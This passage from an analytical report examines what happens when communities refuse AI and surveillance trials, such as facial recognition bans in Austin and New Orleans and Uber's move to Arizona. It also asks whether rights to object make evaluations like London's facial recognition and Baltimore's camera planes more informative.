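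Over five days on an online platform, the participants watched introductory videos, noted their own dealings with the council and responded to five fictional uses of AI, including one that identified people at risk of homelessness. Two days later, 29 of them met for a workshop. ai@cam used their views to set the criteria for a funding programme, and six real projects were then chosen. In May, 26 participants returned to discuss the projects. They watched videos by the project leaders and then spent a day questioning the leaders in person.

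The participants were cautiously optimistic about AI in general but judged the projects very differently. They liked MAPLE, which converts the hand-drawn and scanned maps in planning applications into digital ones, because the task was routine and staff would check the output. They had more doubts about PRISM, which combines data on buildings, weather and tenants' vulnerability to predict which social housing needs repair. An accuracy test would not have addressed the concerns they raised. One participant said, "We're capable of raising problems ourselves, and we do, but then nothing happens." Others asked how a council with a backlog would cope with a list of extra repairs, and whether vulnerable tenants had agreed to this use of their data.

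Some views changed as people learned more. Many participants had assumed that all AI resembled ChatGPT, with its invented answers and heavy energy use, and were surprised to hear that MAPLE was a small system built for one task. An opinion poll would have recorded the mistaken assumption. Participants also proposed terms that a council could attach to almost any trial, such as a named person responsible for each system, public reports of failures as well as successes, and an exit plan in case the project failed.

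The dialogue had some weaknesses as a model for deciding on trials. ai@cam commissioned it, ran the funding programme and supplied the main introductory videos, and the project leaders presented their own work. An academic from another university covered the pros and cons of council AI at the first workshop, but the participants do not seem to have heard from anyone assigned to argue against a particular project, and they had no power to reject one. None of the six projects involved policing or fraud, where opinions would probably have been more divided. The process took six months, twice as long as the Los Angeles pilot.

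A random panel of 26 people can easily leave out small groups. If 5% of residents claim a particular benefit, the panel would include no claimants about a quarter of the time. The Cambridge organisers had a similar problem, and for the second phase they added three people who had taken part only online, to bring in more participants from lower socio-economic groups, particularly those with experience of social housing. A panel on a benefit-fraud trial would need many more claimants than a random sample provides, perhaps half its members. The organisers would have to choose that share, and on a question like Smart Check their choice could easily determine the panel's answer.

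## When a community says no, does the trial move elsewhere?

Refused trials often continue in some other form. Nobody has measured how often, because the record consists of a few cases that journalists, campaigners or accident investigators happened to look into. The outcome seems to depend largely on who wanted the trial. A company can take its product to another city, but a police force or welfare office cannot leave its area, so it has to get the service from someone else, find a way round the rule that stopped it, or give up.

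| Outcome | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency runs the system | Austin's ban on police facial recognition, 2020 | A neighbouring force searched faces for Austin officers |
| A private operator runs it | New Orleans's limits on police facial recognition, 2020 and 2022 | A non-profit sent live alerts to individual officers |
| It continues in another legal form | Denver's vote against a licence-plate-reader contract, 2025 | The mayor's office kept the existing pilot going |
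| It moves to another place | California's dispute with Uber over test cars, 2016 | Uber took the cars to Arizona |
| It ends | Alameda's vote against a cloud-brightening test, 2024 | The researchers do not appear to have sprayed outdoors again |

### Searches by a neighbouring force

In June 2020 Austin, Texas, barred its police from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in emergencies that the city manager approved. MacMillan (2024), who reviewed police documents for the Washington Post, found that Austin officers had since received the results of at least 13 face searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, whose software compares a photo with billions of images taken from social media and other websites. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times, and Leander sent results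 without a clear request in at least seven other cases.

After San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, they asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, which produced no matches. The department admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, but it faced no consequences from the city.

These bans covered an established technique, not a pilot, but a force that loses a pilot could use the same route. Even if all 13 Austin searches fell within the 20 months covered by the emailed requests, from May 2022 to January 2024, that is less than one a month. The true figure may be higher, since requests made by phone leave no email and investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. But a force with its own Clearview account would probably have searched far more often, so the ban may have greatly reduced use of the technology without ending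 it.

In other cities, police can use someone else's facial recognition software without breaking the local ban. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans and found six where officials said police could still get results from someone else. Pittsburgh's ban does not cover technology that another government body operates. In Madison, Wisconsin, police can use results from businesses, and in Easthampton, Massachusetts, they can use results from other agencies but not from businesses. The count is based on what officials thought the bans allowed and does not show how often police used outside results.

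Banning police from requesting a facial recognition search also does not stop other agencies from offering one. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photo through its own software and sent back a name. The police said that officers had already recognised him. To close this gap, a city has to ban police from using the results, whoever produced them. Austin passed such a ban, but some of its officers still used results from searches run by others.

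The federal government may soon make outside searches much easier. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a Department of Homeland Security document that sets out plans to give local police the facial recognition that federal immigration agents use. Pittsburgh's ban, as worded, probably wouldn't cover a federal app. The ACLU's model bill would require the council to approve the app, because the bill covers borrowed tools as well as purchased ones.

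### New Orleans and its private cameras

New Orleans banned police facial recognition and predictive policing in a 2020 ordinance. In July 2022, during a rise in homicides, the council voted to let the police request facial recognition searches when investigating certain crimes. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* gives the vote as 5 to 2, while Police Magazine (2022) gives it as 4 to 2. Two weeks after the vote, the council added safeguards. It had planned to require a judge's approval for each request, but dropped this after the judges said they did not know enough about the technology.

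Under these rules, the police sent requests to a data-sharing centre at the state police headquarters and reported every quarter to a council committee. They could ask for a limited search after the event in a serious investigation, but could not scan crowds live or receive real-time alerts, according to *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update.

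Officers could get live alerts from a private network instead. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It now connects about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, whose owners pay at least $20 a month. In 2022 Lagarde added live facial recognition, which about 200 of the cameras can run. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that the software looks for about 250 people on Project NOLA's "hot lists". Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative.

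The 2022 rules had barred the police from using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". Project NOLA had no contract with the city. Officers downloaded its app and signed up for alerts individually, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025). Stanley (2026) recounts for the ACLU, in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, that the alerts played a part in dozens of arrests over two years before the public learned of them.

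In April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts because they might be illegal, and the Washington Post reported on the system the following month. Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have let the police and their private partners use live facial recognition under reporting rules. The council postponed the vote several times, and one sponsor withdrew the proposal that August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*. Kirkpatrick preferred a system run by the city, but that idea stalled too. The ACLU of Louisiana said this was partly because of fear that state or federal agencies would take over the system for immigration enforcement.

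Project NOLA kept its cameras running during the pause and went on sending matches to the state police and federal agencies. In May 2025, when ten inmates escaped from the city's jail, the cameras found two of them within ten minutes of the state police sending the inmates' details, and officers arrested one. Lagarde also told NPR that he still sent the city police "unsolicited" tips about people they were looking for.

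Some officers sent photos to Lagarde instead of waiting for tips. Emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained show that they were still doing so in November 2025, seven months into the pause. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley thinks it is reasonable to presume that the practice continues, but the records he relies on end in November 2025.

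The private operator also decided when the police could watch the cameras. In September 2025 Project NOLA cut off the department's remote access because footage of a homicide had reached a television company. It restored access after a meeting with Kirkpatrick on 4 November but left the face alerts off, according to Biometric Update. Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government one because anyone who hosts a camera can unplug it, but the people who walk past the cameras cannot do that and did not elect him.

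In August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Project NOLA's network was still growing that month, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. By early December the council does not appear to have authorised or clearly prohibited the live alerts.

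Lagarde started the private network 11 years before the ban, so the ban did not create it, and he added facial recognition in the year the council relaxed its rules. But because the council never allowed a public system, his network was the only source of live alerts. It operates with fewer checks than the council had demanded even for ordinary searches. Public-records law does not apply to it in the same way as to the police, and Wollenweber says that Lagarde alone decides who goes on the hot lists.

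### The same trial under another name

An agency can sometimes continue a trial by changing its legal form. After Denver's council voted down a larger contract for licence-plate readers, the mayor's office could still extend the pilot for a sum too small to need a council vote. The New Orleans police claimed that an officer who asks someone else to run a face search is not using facial recognition. In San Francisco, Proposition E now lets the police use a new tool for a year before submitting a policy.

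This kind of displacement is probably the easiest to prevent. A council can write a rule that covers extensions, free trials and requests to outsiders, as some ordinances already do. Portland, Oregon, went further and barred businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, which would rule out something like Project NOLA there. Such rules still need someone willing to enforce them, as Austin and San Francisco found.

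### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began a self-driving car service in San Francisco without the state test permit that 20 other companies had. It argued that it did not need one, because its cars could not drive themselves continuously. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars but invited Uber to apply for a permit. Uber declined, and the next day the cars left for Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said, "California may not want you, but we do," according to VOA's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California to Arizona* (2016).

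On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber's design relied on the person at the wheel to handle emergencies, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

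San Francisco did not turn Uber's trial away, though people sometimes cite this death as a consequence of such a refusal. The decision belonged to the state, which had offered Uber a permit. Uber accepted one less than three months later, when California allowed it to run two cars with 48 approved backup drivers, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. Arizona's governor had been encouraging tests since 2015. By the time of the crash, Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, a much larger operation than the one it took out of San Francisco. It might well have expanded there even if it had stayed in San Francisco.

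The move did not cause the failures inside the car either. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. California required a trained operator who actively monitored the car, but the NTSB's list of the state's conditions does not include a second operator or working emergency brakes, so Uber could probably have tested the same car legally in San Francisco.

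Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which had far fewer requirements for testing them. The state did not require an application for cars with an operator inside, so Uber did not submit one to the transport department. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, and that Arizona's insufficient oversight, Uber's poor safety culture and the pedestrian's own actions contributed. A review of Uber's safety plans might have revealed that the company had no safety division and rarely checked on its operators.

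Trials can also move to places with stricter rules. After the crash, Pennsylvania published testing guidance, and Uber obtained a permit there. The company restarted testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 in Tempe.

### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

Trials of genetically modified mosquitoes offer a longer record of what happens after a local vote. The British company Oxitec wanted to release male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, a species that spreads dengue, with a gene that kills their offspring. The local mosquito control district first planned the trial for Key West. After the city commission objected in 2012, the district chose Key Haven, a nearby suburb. In November 2016, about 65% of Key Haven's voters opposed the trial, while about 58% of voters across the county supported it.

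The votes were advisory, but the district dropped Key Haven and looked for another site in the county. In spring 2021 Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key, all less than 50 miles from Key Haven. The district's board had approved the trial, and residents had no separate vote on it.

Key Haven's refusal therefore moved the trial along the island chain. It may also have delayed the trial, but Oxitec spent part of those four and a half years developing a different mosquito, whose female offspring die while the males survive, and a different federal agency had taken over the approval. Counting only the places where trials happen would miss these changes to the product and its review.

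### How many refusals stop a trial?

Suppose a vendor needs 5 test sites and has 20 candidate cities. If up to 15 cities refuse, the vendor can still run all 5 trials in the others, so those refusals only change where the trials take place. The number of trials falls only if a sixteenth city refuses.

The example assumes that the cities are interchangeable and that moving costs nothing. This is nearly true for products such as licence-plate readers, which work much the same way in any suburb. It is much less true for a driverless taxi company that wants to prove itself in London, or for British Transport Police, which can only test cameras in the stations it polices. A single refusal stops a trial that depends on one place.

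Fixed grants work like the vendor in the example. In 2026 the US Justice Department offered $300 million to cities and local governments that would adopt high-tech policing and cooperate with federal priorities, including mass deportation. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”* that New Orleans considered applying but decided on 31 August not to. If the department still spends the whole sum, that refusal leaves more money for the cities that say yes.

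### Trials that end

In April 2024 researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying tiny particles of sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier and museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to learn how the particles spread, a step towards brightening clouds to reflect more sunlight. The city halted the test in May, saying it violated the ship's lease. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk to the surrounding community, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the test resume.

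The researchers could in principle have gone elsewhere. They had hoped to follow the Alameda test with a much larger one over the ocean, but they do not appear to have carried out either test at another site. A controversial experiment that depends on donors and a university's reputation may be harder to move than a commercial product. Tennessee's ban on such spraying in 2024 and Florida's in 2025 also reduced the number of possible hosts.

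Chicago and Detroit invested in live facial recognition systems but never turned them on, according to Stanley, because officials realised how much opposition they would face. Of three small US jurisdictions that bought face-recognition cameras for public places, two quickly backed off. Tampa's police deployed a system in 2001 and gave it up after it failed to identify a single person on their database. None of these cases involved a formal veto, and Tampa's software did not work, so they are weak evidence of what a right to object achieves. They do show that a system dropped in one place does not always move to another.

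A halt to a technology's use can also be temporary. New York's police gave up their robot dog in 2021 but bought two in 2023 under a new mayor. New Orleans reversed its facial recognition ban within two years. San Diego shut off its licence-plate readers only in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether its police will seek the same data from neighbouring forces.

### Who ends up hosting?

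If refusals mostly change where trials take place, it matters which communities are left to host them. Suppose that 10 of the 20 candidate cities are rich and 10 are poor. A vendor picking 5 at random would choose 2.5 poor cities on average. Now suppose that 8 rich cities refuse, because their residents have the time and the lawyers to do so, but only 2 poor ones do. Two rich cities and eight poor ones remain, so if the vendor still picks 5 at random, an average of 4 will be poor, even though it isn't targeting poor cities.

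No study appears to have tested whether AI trials move elsewhere when a community objects. The closest evidence comes from hazardous waste. Hamilton (1995) found that US waste companies, when planning where to expand their plants between 1987 and 1992, tended to avoid areas where residents were likely to organise against them, which he measured by voter turnout. This explained the companies' choices better than racial prejudice did. Surveillance vendors might also avoid areas where they expect opposition, but a camera is easier to install than a waste plant is to build, and some residents want cameras.

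The AI cases do not clearly fit either pattern. New Orleans is majority-Black and has live facial recognition, which most US cities have avoided. But Project NOLA's face-recognition cameras are mainly in the French Quarter and two nearby business districts, where they scan many tourists and office workers. After local groups campaigned against the federal policing money, the city also turned that down, despite a budget crisis and state pressure. Organised opposition is therefore not confined to wealthy white suburbs, though a poorer city gives up more when it refuses a grant.

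The woman who died in Tempe had no home address. The people most exposed to a street trial may have the least say in any vote, but one death is not enough to establish whom displaced trials usually harm.

### What a proper study would count

The refusals in Austin, San Francisco, New Orleans, Denver and Key Haven, and California's dispute with Uber, all led to some form of displacement, but Alameda's refusal did not. These seven cases are weak evidence that refusals only move trials. Even in a random sample, six out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%, and this sample is far from random. Journalists are more likely to write about a refused system that turns up elsewhere than about a trial that quietly ends. The bias may also run the other way, because secret workarounds may never come to light.

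In a better study, researchers would list every trial that a council, board or referendum rejected over several years, including proposals that agencies withdrew to avoid defeat, and follow each one for perhaps two years. They would record whether the same vendor opened a new site, whether the agency got the service from someone else, and how much people used the system compared with the original plan. They would also record the income and racial make-up of the place that refused and the place that accepted.

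To test whether refusals push trials elsewhere, researchers would have to compare refused trials with approved ones, because successful vendors expand constantly. If a camera company signs up ten new cities a year whatever happens, its arrival in a neighbouring suburb after a refusal doesn't show that the refusal sent it there. They would have to show that vendors turn to new places more often after a refusal than after an approval.

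Use by other agencies and private operators would be the hardest to count. San Francisco's five searches are public because the surveillance ordinance requires the police to report each year on how they used such tools. Austin's 13 came out through records requests and anonymously leaked documents, and Project NOLA does not have to publish anything. A council that wants to know whether its refusal worked could require its police to log every search another organisation runs for them, whether or not the police asked for it.

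## Does a right to object make trials teach more about safety?

Public objections have sometimes led an agency to announce a trial and let outsiders evaluate it, but they have rarely made anyone measure errors properly. If the places where a system would do the most harm use a formal power to refuse it, the results from the remaining places will make it look safer than it is. Nobody appears to have compared AI trials in places that have such a power with trials in places that lack it, so the evidence comes from evaluations of individual trials and from research on other public programmes.

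### What a useful trial needs

An agency can run a trial for months and still learn almost nothing reliable. To find out how often and for whom a system fails, it needs:

- A question fixed beforehand. Staff write down what they want to know and which result would count as failure. Otherwise they can pick the most flattering figure afterwards, citing arrests if there were many and deterrence if there were few.
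- A comparison. Fifty arrests near a camera mean little unless officials know how many the same officers would have made without it.
- Counted errors, including misses as well as false alarms. Misses are harder to count because nobody gets an alert. Testers often have to plant cases, for example by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the camera.
- Published results, with enough detail for outsiders to check them.
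- A real chance of stopping. Staff have little reason to look for failures if the agency will adopt the system whatever they find.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows that a public service can meet all these conditions. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software sorted the scans by risk and sent most of them to a single radiologist. The researchers set a minimum cancer detection rate for the software group in advance and checked partway through whether the group had reached it. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. The false-positive rates were 1.5% and 1.4%.

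To count misses, the researchers followed the women for about two years and recorded cancers that doctors found between screenings. The rates, published in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

No town had a veto over this trial. The discipline came from medical research, where an ethics board must approve a study before it starts and journals expect a registered plan. Police forces, schools and welfare offices can often start a trial without either, and the results are much more uneven:

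| Trial | Question fixed beforehand | Comparison | Errors counted | Results published | Real chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening, 2021–22 | Yes | Ordinary screening, assigned at random | False alarms and misses | Yes | Yes |
| London facial recognition, 2016–19 | On accuracy, but not on usefulness | None reported for usefulness | False matches | Yes, including an independent review | Doubtful |
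| Baltimore camera planes, 2020 | Yes | Similar crimes without aerial evidence | Departures from the stated rules | Yes, by outside evaluators | Yes |
| New York subway scanners, 2024 | Only a general aim, to judge effectiveness | None reported | False alarms only | Four sentences | Yes |

### Facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six, which Fussey observed from briefing to debriefing. Fussey and Murray could analyse 42 of the software's matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and decided to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks showed that 14 of the remaining 22 were the wrong person. Only eight of the 42 matches (19%) were verifiably correct.

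These figures also show how well the human check worked. If all 16 rejections were right, officers caught just over half of the software's 30 known false matches. With so few matches, the true share could be quite different, but a laboratory test could not have produced this figure. The observers also saw a likely reason why officers missed the rest. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible, and whenever they did, officers tried to stop the person.

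The force had planned the technical side of the trial far better than the rest. Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for learning whether the cameras were useful to the police. They also criticised the force for mixing research with live policing. A person who avoids the cameras is, in research terms, declining to take part, but an officer may treat this as suspicious. Avoiding the cameras could mean crossing the street or, at one site, walking for an extra 18 minutes.

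The police could have put volunteers on the watchlist, as a trial in Berlin did, or recorded matches without stopping anyone, as in some US trials. It is unclear whether they considered either method. They adopted the cameras for regular use in January 2020, six months after the independent report, and do not seem to have said in advance what result would have kept them from doing so.

### Camera planes over Baltimore

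In 2016 police in Baltimore, Maryland, used a plane with powerful cameras to record the city. The press revealed the flights, and the police ended them after a public backlash, according to *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research* by the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school. The National Policing Institute's *A review of the Baltimore Police Department's use of persistent surveillance* (2017) concluded that the flights might help solve crimes, but called for a more rigorous evaluation before police used them on a larger scale.

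The planes returned in May 2020, this time with a public announcement. The pilot was set to last 180 days and targeted murder, non-fatal shootings, armed robbery and carjacking. It had four outside evaluators, according to the Schaefer Center for Public Policy's *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (2020). The images were too coarse to identify anyone, but analysts could follow a person or vehicle from a crime scene to a street camera or licence-plate reader that recorded more detail.

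The research organisation RAND examined whether the planes helped to solve crimes. They provided evidence on only 10% of the target crimes, according to RAND's announcement of its preliminary findings (2021). The planes flew only by day. The operator had planned to use three but started with one, added another nearly two months later and never used the third.

RAND then looked at crimes that the police had not solved within a day. The clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it, which suggests about 11 extra solved crimes in six months. The pilot cost $3.7 million, or roughly $340,000 per extra solved crime.

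This comparison was much better than none, but the cases with aerial evidence may have differed in other ways. For example, daytime crimes may have more witnesses. RAND also warned that criminals might have switched to committing crimes at night, and that detectives might have had less time for other cases. It planned a citywide analysis for April 2022 to deal with these problems.

The city's spending board cancelled the contract in February 2021 without waiting for it. That June a federal appeals court held that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The officials and judges stopped the pilot for reasons other than its measured performance.

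### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In March 2024 Mayor Eric Adams announced that New York would test weapons scanners in the subway. The city's surveillance law required a waiting period before the test could start. The scanners, made by Evolv, look like walk-through metal detectors and use sensors and AI to distinguish weapons from other objects (City & State, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported accusations that Evolv had doctored software test results to make its scanners look more effective.

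The pilot lasted 30 days and covered 20 stations. A four-sentence police statement reported 2,749 scans and 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused. Officers found 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reported. amNewYork could not establish whether the false alarms were for knives or guns.

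The false-positive rate was 4.29%, but if each knife set off one alert, about 130 alerts produced only 12 knives, so roughly nine alerts in ten were false. The figures also cannot show how many guns the scanners missed, and perhaps nobody they scanned was carrying one. Even with perfect scanners, finding no guns in a sample of this size could not rule out that about one rider in 900 carried one. To test for misses, the police could have sent officers through with unloaded guns, but they published no figure for misses. After the pilot, they said they had not signed a contract with Evolv.

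### What objections changed

Baltimore is the best example of a trial that improved after objections, because the same police force tried the same technology before and after a backlash. But the backlash did not involve a formal right to object, and it is not the only explanation for the improvement. According to 1619 Education, Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that paid for the 2020 pilot, also paid for the outside evaluations.

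Fussey and Murray note that in Britain, the Home Office paid for most of the South Wales Police trial of facial recognition and required an independent evaluation, whereas the Metropolitan Police funded its own trials. A funder's money or conditions may therefore explain good evaluation just as well as public pressure does.

Objectors can still improve a trial by raising questions that the agency would not ask. In Baltimore, RAND measured solved crimes, while the Policing Project examined privacy and civil liberties. The Policing Project's auditors found that the police had requested tracking that was not linked to any crime scene, and had kept far more data, for far longer, than their public statements suggested. The tracking inevitably had unequal racial effects because of where the planes flew and where the street cameras stood. RAND's analysis would not have revealed any of this. The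 audit cost $80,000, according to 1619 Education, or about 2% of the pilot's cost.

Not all residents shared the auditors' worries. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020) reports that a survey of almost 850 residents found some support for the flights, despite mostly negative press coverage.

In London, campaigners from Liberty and Big Brother Watch stood near the cameras at almost every deployment and saw many of the stops. Fussey and Murray interviewed both groups. A police ethics panel also reviewed the trials. According to the Greater London Authority, the force said it had adopted some of the panel's recommendations and would adopt the rest as the trial continued. This changed how the police ran the deployments, but did not give them a plan for measuring usefulness.

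In New York, the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, had warned in July that the scanners would trigger false alarms, according to its *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns*. The police did count false alarms, but any scanner test would probably do so. Opponents could comment during the waiting period but could not make the police count misses or refusals.

A change that satisfies objectors can even reduce how much a trial teaches. After Lockport's school district agreed to leave pupils off its watchlist, nobody could learn whether the cameras would spot an armed pupil. Meeting an objection also does not necessarily remove the harm, as the live trial of Smart Check showed.

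Reporting duties have a similarly mixed record, as the nearly empty annual reports in San Francisco show. A council would learn more if it specified the figures it wanted before approving a trial and withdrew permission if the agency failed to publish them. New York's council had no such power over the scanners.

### Willing places are not typical places

Even a trial that counts every error can mislead officials if its hosts are unusual. The best evidence comes from an energy-saving programme run by the US company Opower, which posts households a report that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

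Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used the first ten trials to predict the energy savings in the next 101. Conditions for prediction were unusually good, because the ten trials covered 508,000 households in different parts of the country and he could adjust for many differences between households. His predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports at the time put the savings at around 2% of energy use, so the error was roughly a fifth to a third of that figure. In a national programme, it would equal $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity.

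Each trial was sound in itself because it assigned the reports to households at random, but the utilities that went first weren't typical. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Utilities also tended to start with heavy users, who had more to save, and expand to everyone else later.

Allcott also describes a case that involved physical harm, in which two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on hardened arteries in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part, so the risk was measured under unusually safe conditions. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some of their patients.

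A similar bias affects government policy in China, where ministries often try out a reform in selected places first. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. More than 80% took place in areas that were richer than those left out. Nearly half of this skew came from political incentives. For example, local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more likely to take part, and ministers' political ties influenced which places they chose.

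Local politicians also worked harder to make the experiments succeed. Their governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area under trial, and this extra spending disappeared when the policy went national. A police force that assigned its best officers to a facial recognition pilot could inflate the pilot's results in the same way.

The central government did not fully correct for these distortions. A policy was more likely to become national if its test site happened to receive a windfall from land sales, although the windfall was no evidence of the policy's merits. After the rollout, places similar to the test sites benefited more than others. Wang and Yang reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2025.

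Neither study is about vetoes. In both, the programmes looked better than they were, mostly because eager or favoured places came forward, not because reluctant places refused. Refusals could make a programme look worse than it is. If well-organised, wealthy cities turn trials down and poorer ones host them, a trial may overstate the harm in the rest of the country.

Selection does not always make a programme look more effective than it is, and sometimes it makes little difference. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites research on a US federal reading programme whose average effect was significantly smaller in hand-picked districts than in all the districts that received funding. *Lurking Inferential Monsters* (2019) reports 14 comparisons in British schools that found no evidence of substantial selection bias. However, it warns that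 hidden differences could still matter for "more radical interventions", which would probably include cameras that scan children's faces.

### How refusals can hide harm

Suppose a national agency wants to try software that decides which benefit payments to hold back for checking. Ten districts have 10,000 claimants each. The software wrongly delays payments to 2% of claimants in six districts and 7% in the other four, where more people have irregular earnings. The average across all ten districts is 4%.

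The four districts refuse the trial because they suspect that the software will treat their claimants badly. The researchers count every error in the other six districts and correctly report an error rate of 2%. The agency then introduces the software everywhere, expecting it to harm 2,000 people, but it harms 4,000. In the four districts that refused, the software causes 2,800 wrong delays instead of the 800 the agency expected.

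Nothing in the trial's results would reveal the mistake. A longer trial in the same six districts would only make the 2% estimate more precise. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) argues that, in general, an experiment alone cannot reveal this kind of bias, because the bias comes from differences between the people tested and the people the policy will affect.

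Whether the bias does damage depends on the districts' rights after the trial. If the four districts can also refuse the final system, 2% is the right figure for the places that will use it. The worst arrangement lets districts refuse trials but not adoption, because the trial data then leave out the riskiest districts, which still get the software.

Researchers could correct the estimate if they knew each district's type and just one of the four districts agreed to take part. They would weight the low-risk result at 60% and the high-risk result at 40%, which brings the average back to 4%. Similarly, *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* discusses replacing a site that declines with another from the same group. It is hard to group sites in advance, though, because detailed information on what makes them respond differently is rarely available for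 every site.

Officials can also limit the damage by treating results from biased trial sites sceptically. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) simulated decisions about a programme that trains migrants to use mobile money. Policymakers who took results from extremely biased sites at face value did very poorly, while those who fully allowed for the bias lost less.

Poor counting can distort the estimate as much as missing districts. If all ten districts took part but staff recorded only half of the wrong delays, the researchers would also report 2%. Suppose instead that the agency had to count every wrong delay because councils could refuse the trial, and only two of the four high-risk districts refused. The researchers would then report an average of 3.25%, much closer to the true rate. Whether a right to object improves the estimate therefore depends on how much it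 improves the counting and how many high-risk districts drop out.

### Why each place would rather wait

Refusals might also leave too few trials. Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. But its residents bear the costs and risks, while everyone else can use the results. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) was an early analysis of how this weakens politicians' incentive to experiment.

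*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models the problem with two districts. For example, two similar cities could each try a new system. A trial costs £300,000 and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the system is worth £1 million to each city that adopts it. A city on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit of £500,000 is more than the cost.

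If the city's neighbour is already running a trial, the city can copy it if it succeeds. The city's own trial would then help only if it succeeded and the neighbour's failed. The chance of that is 25%, so the trial is worth £250,000 to the city, which is less than it costs, and the city waits. But both cities could use the result, so the trial would be worth £500,000 to them together, which is more than it costs.

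Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, used a different model and found that local governments typically experiment less than would be best for everyone. He also found exceptions. Places that differ a lot cannot learn much from each other, so they have more reason to run their own trials. If there are several new policies to try, a place may learn more by testing one that its neighbours have not.

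These models are about money and policy, not people whom software wrongly flags, but the argument could apply even more strongly to a risky trial. A council that allows one must answer to residents whom the police wrongly stop, and gets no credit for the mistakes that other cities avoid as a result. A veto lets it leave the trial to another council. Without a veto, a national agency can choose the host, which solves the shortage of trials by imposing the risk on the host's residents.

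Publishing results does not solve the problem and could make it worse. Callander and Harstad find that the easier it is to copy a neighbour's success, the more tempting it is to wait for others to experiment. A rule requiring every city to publish a full evaluation might therefore make each trial more useful but reduce the number of trials.

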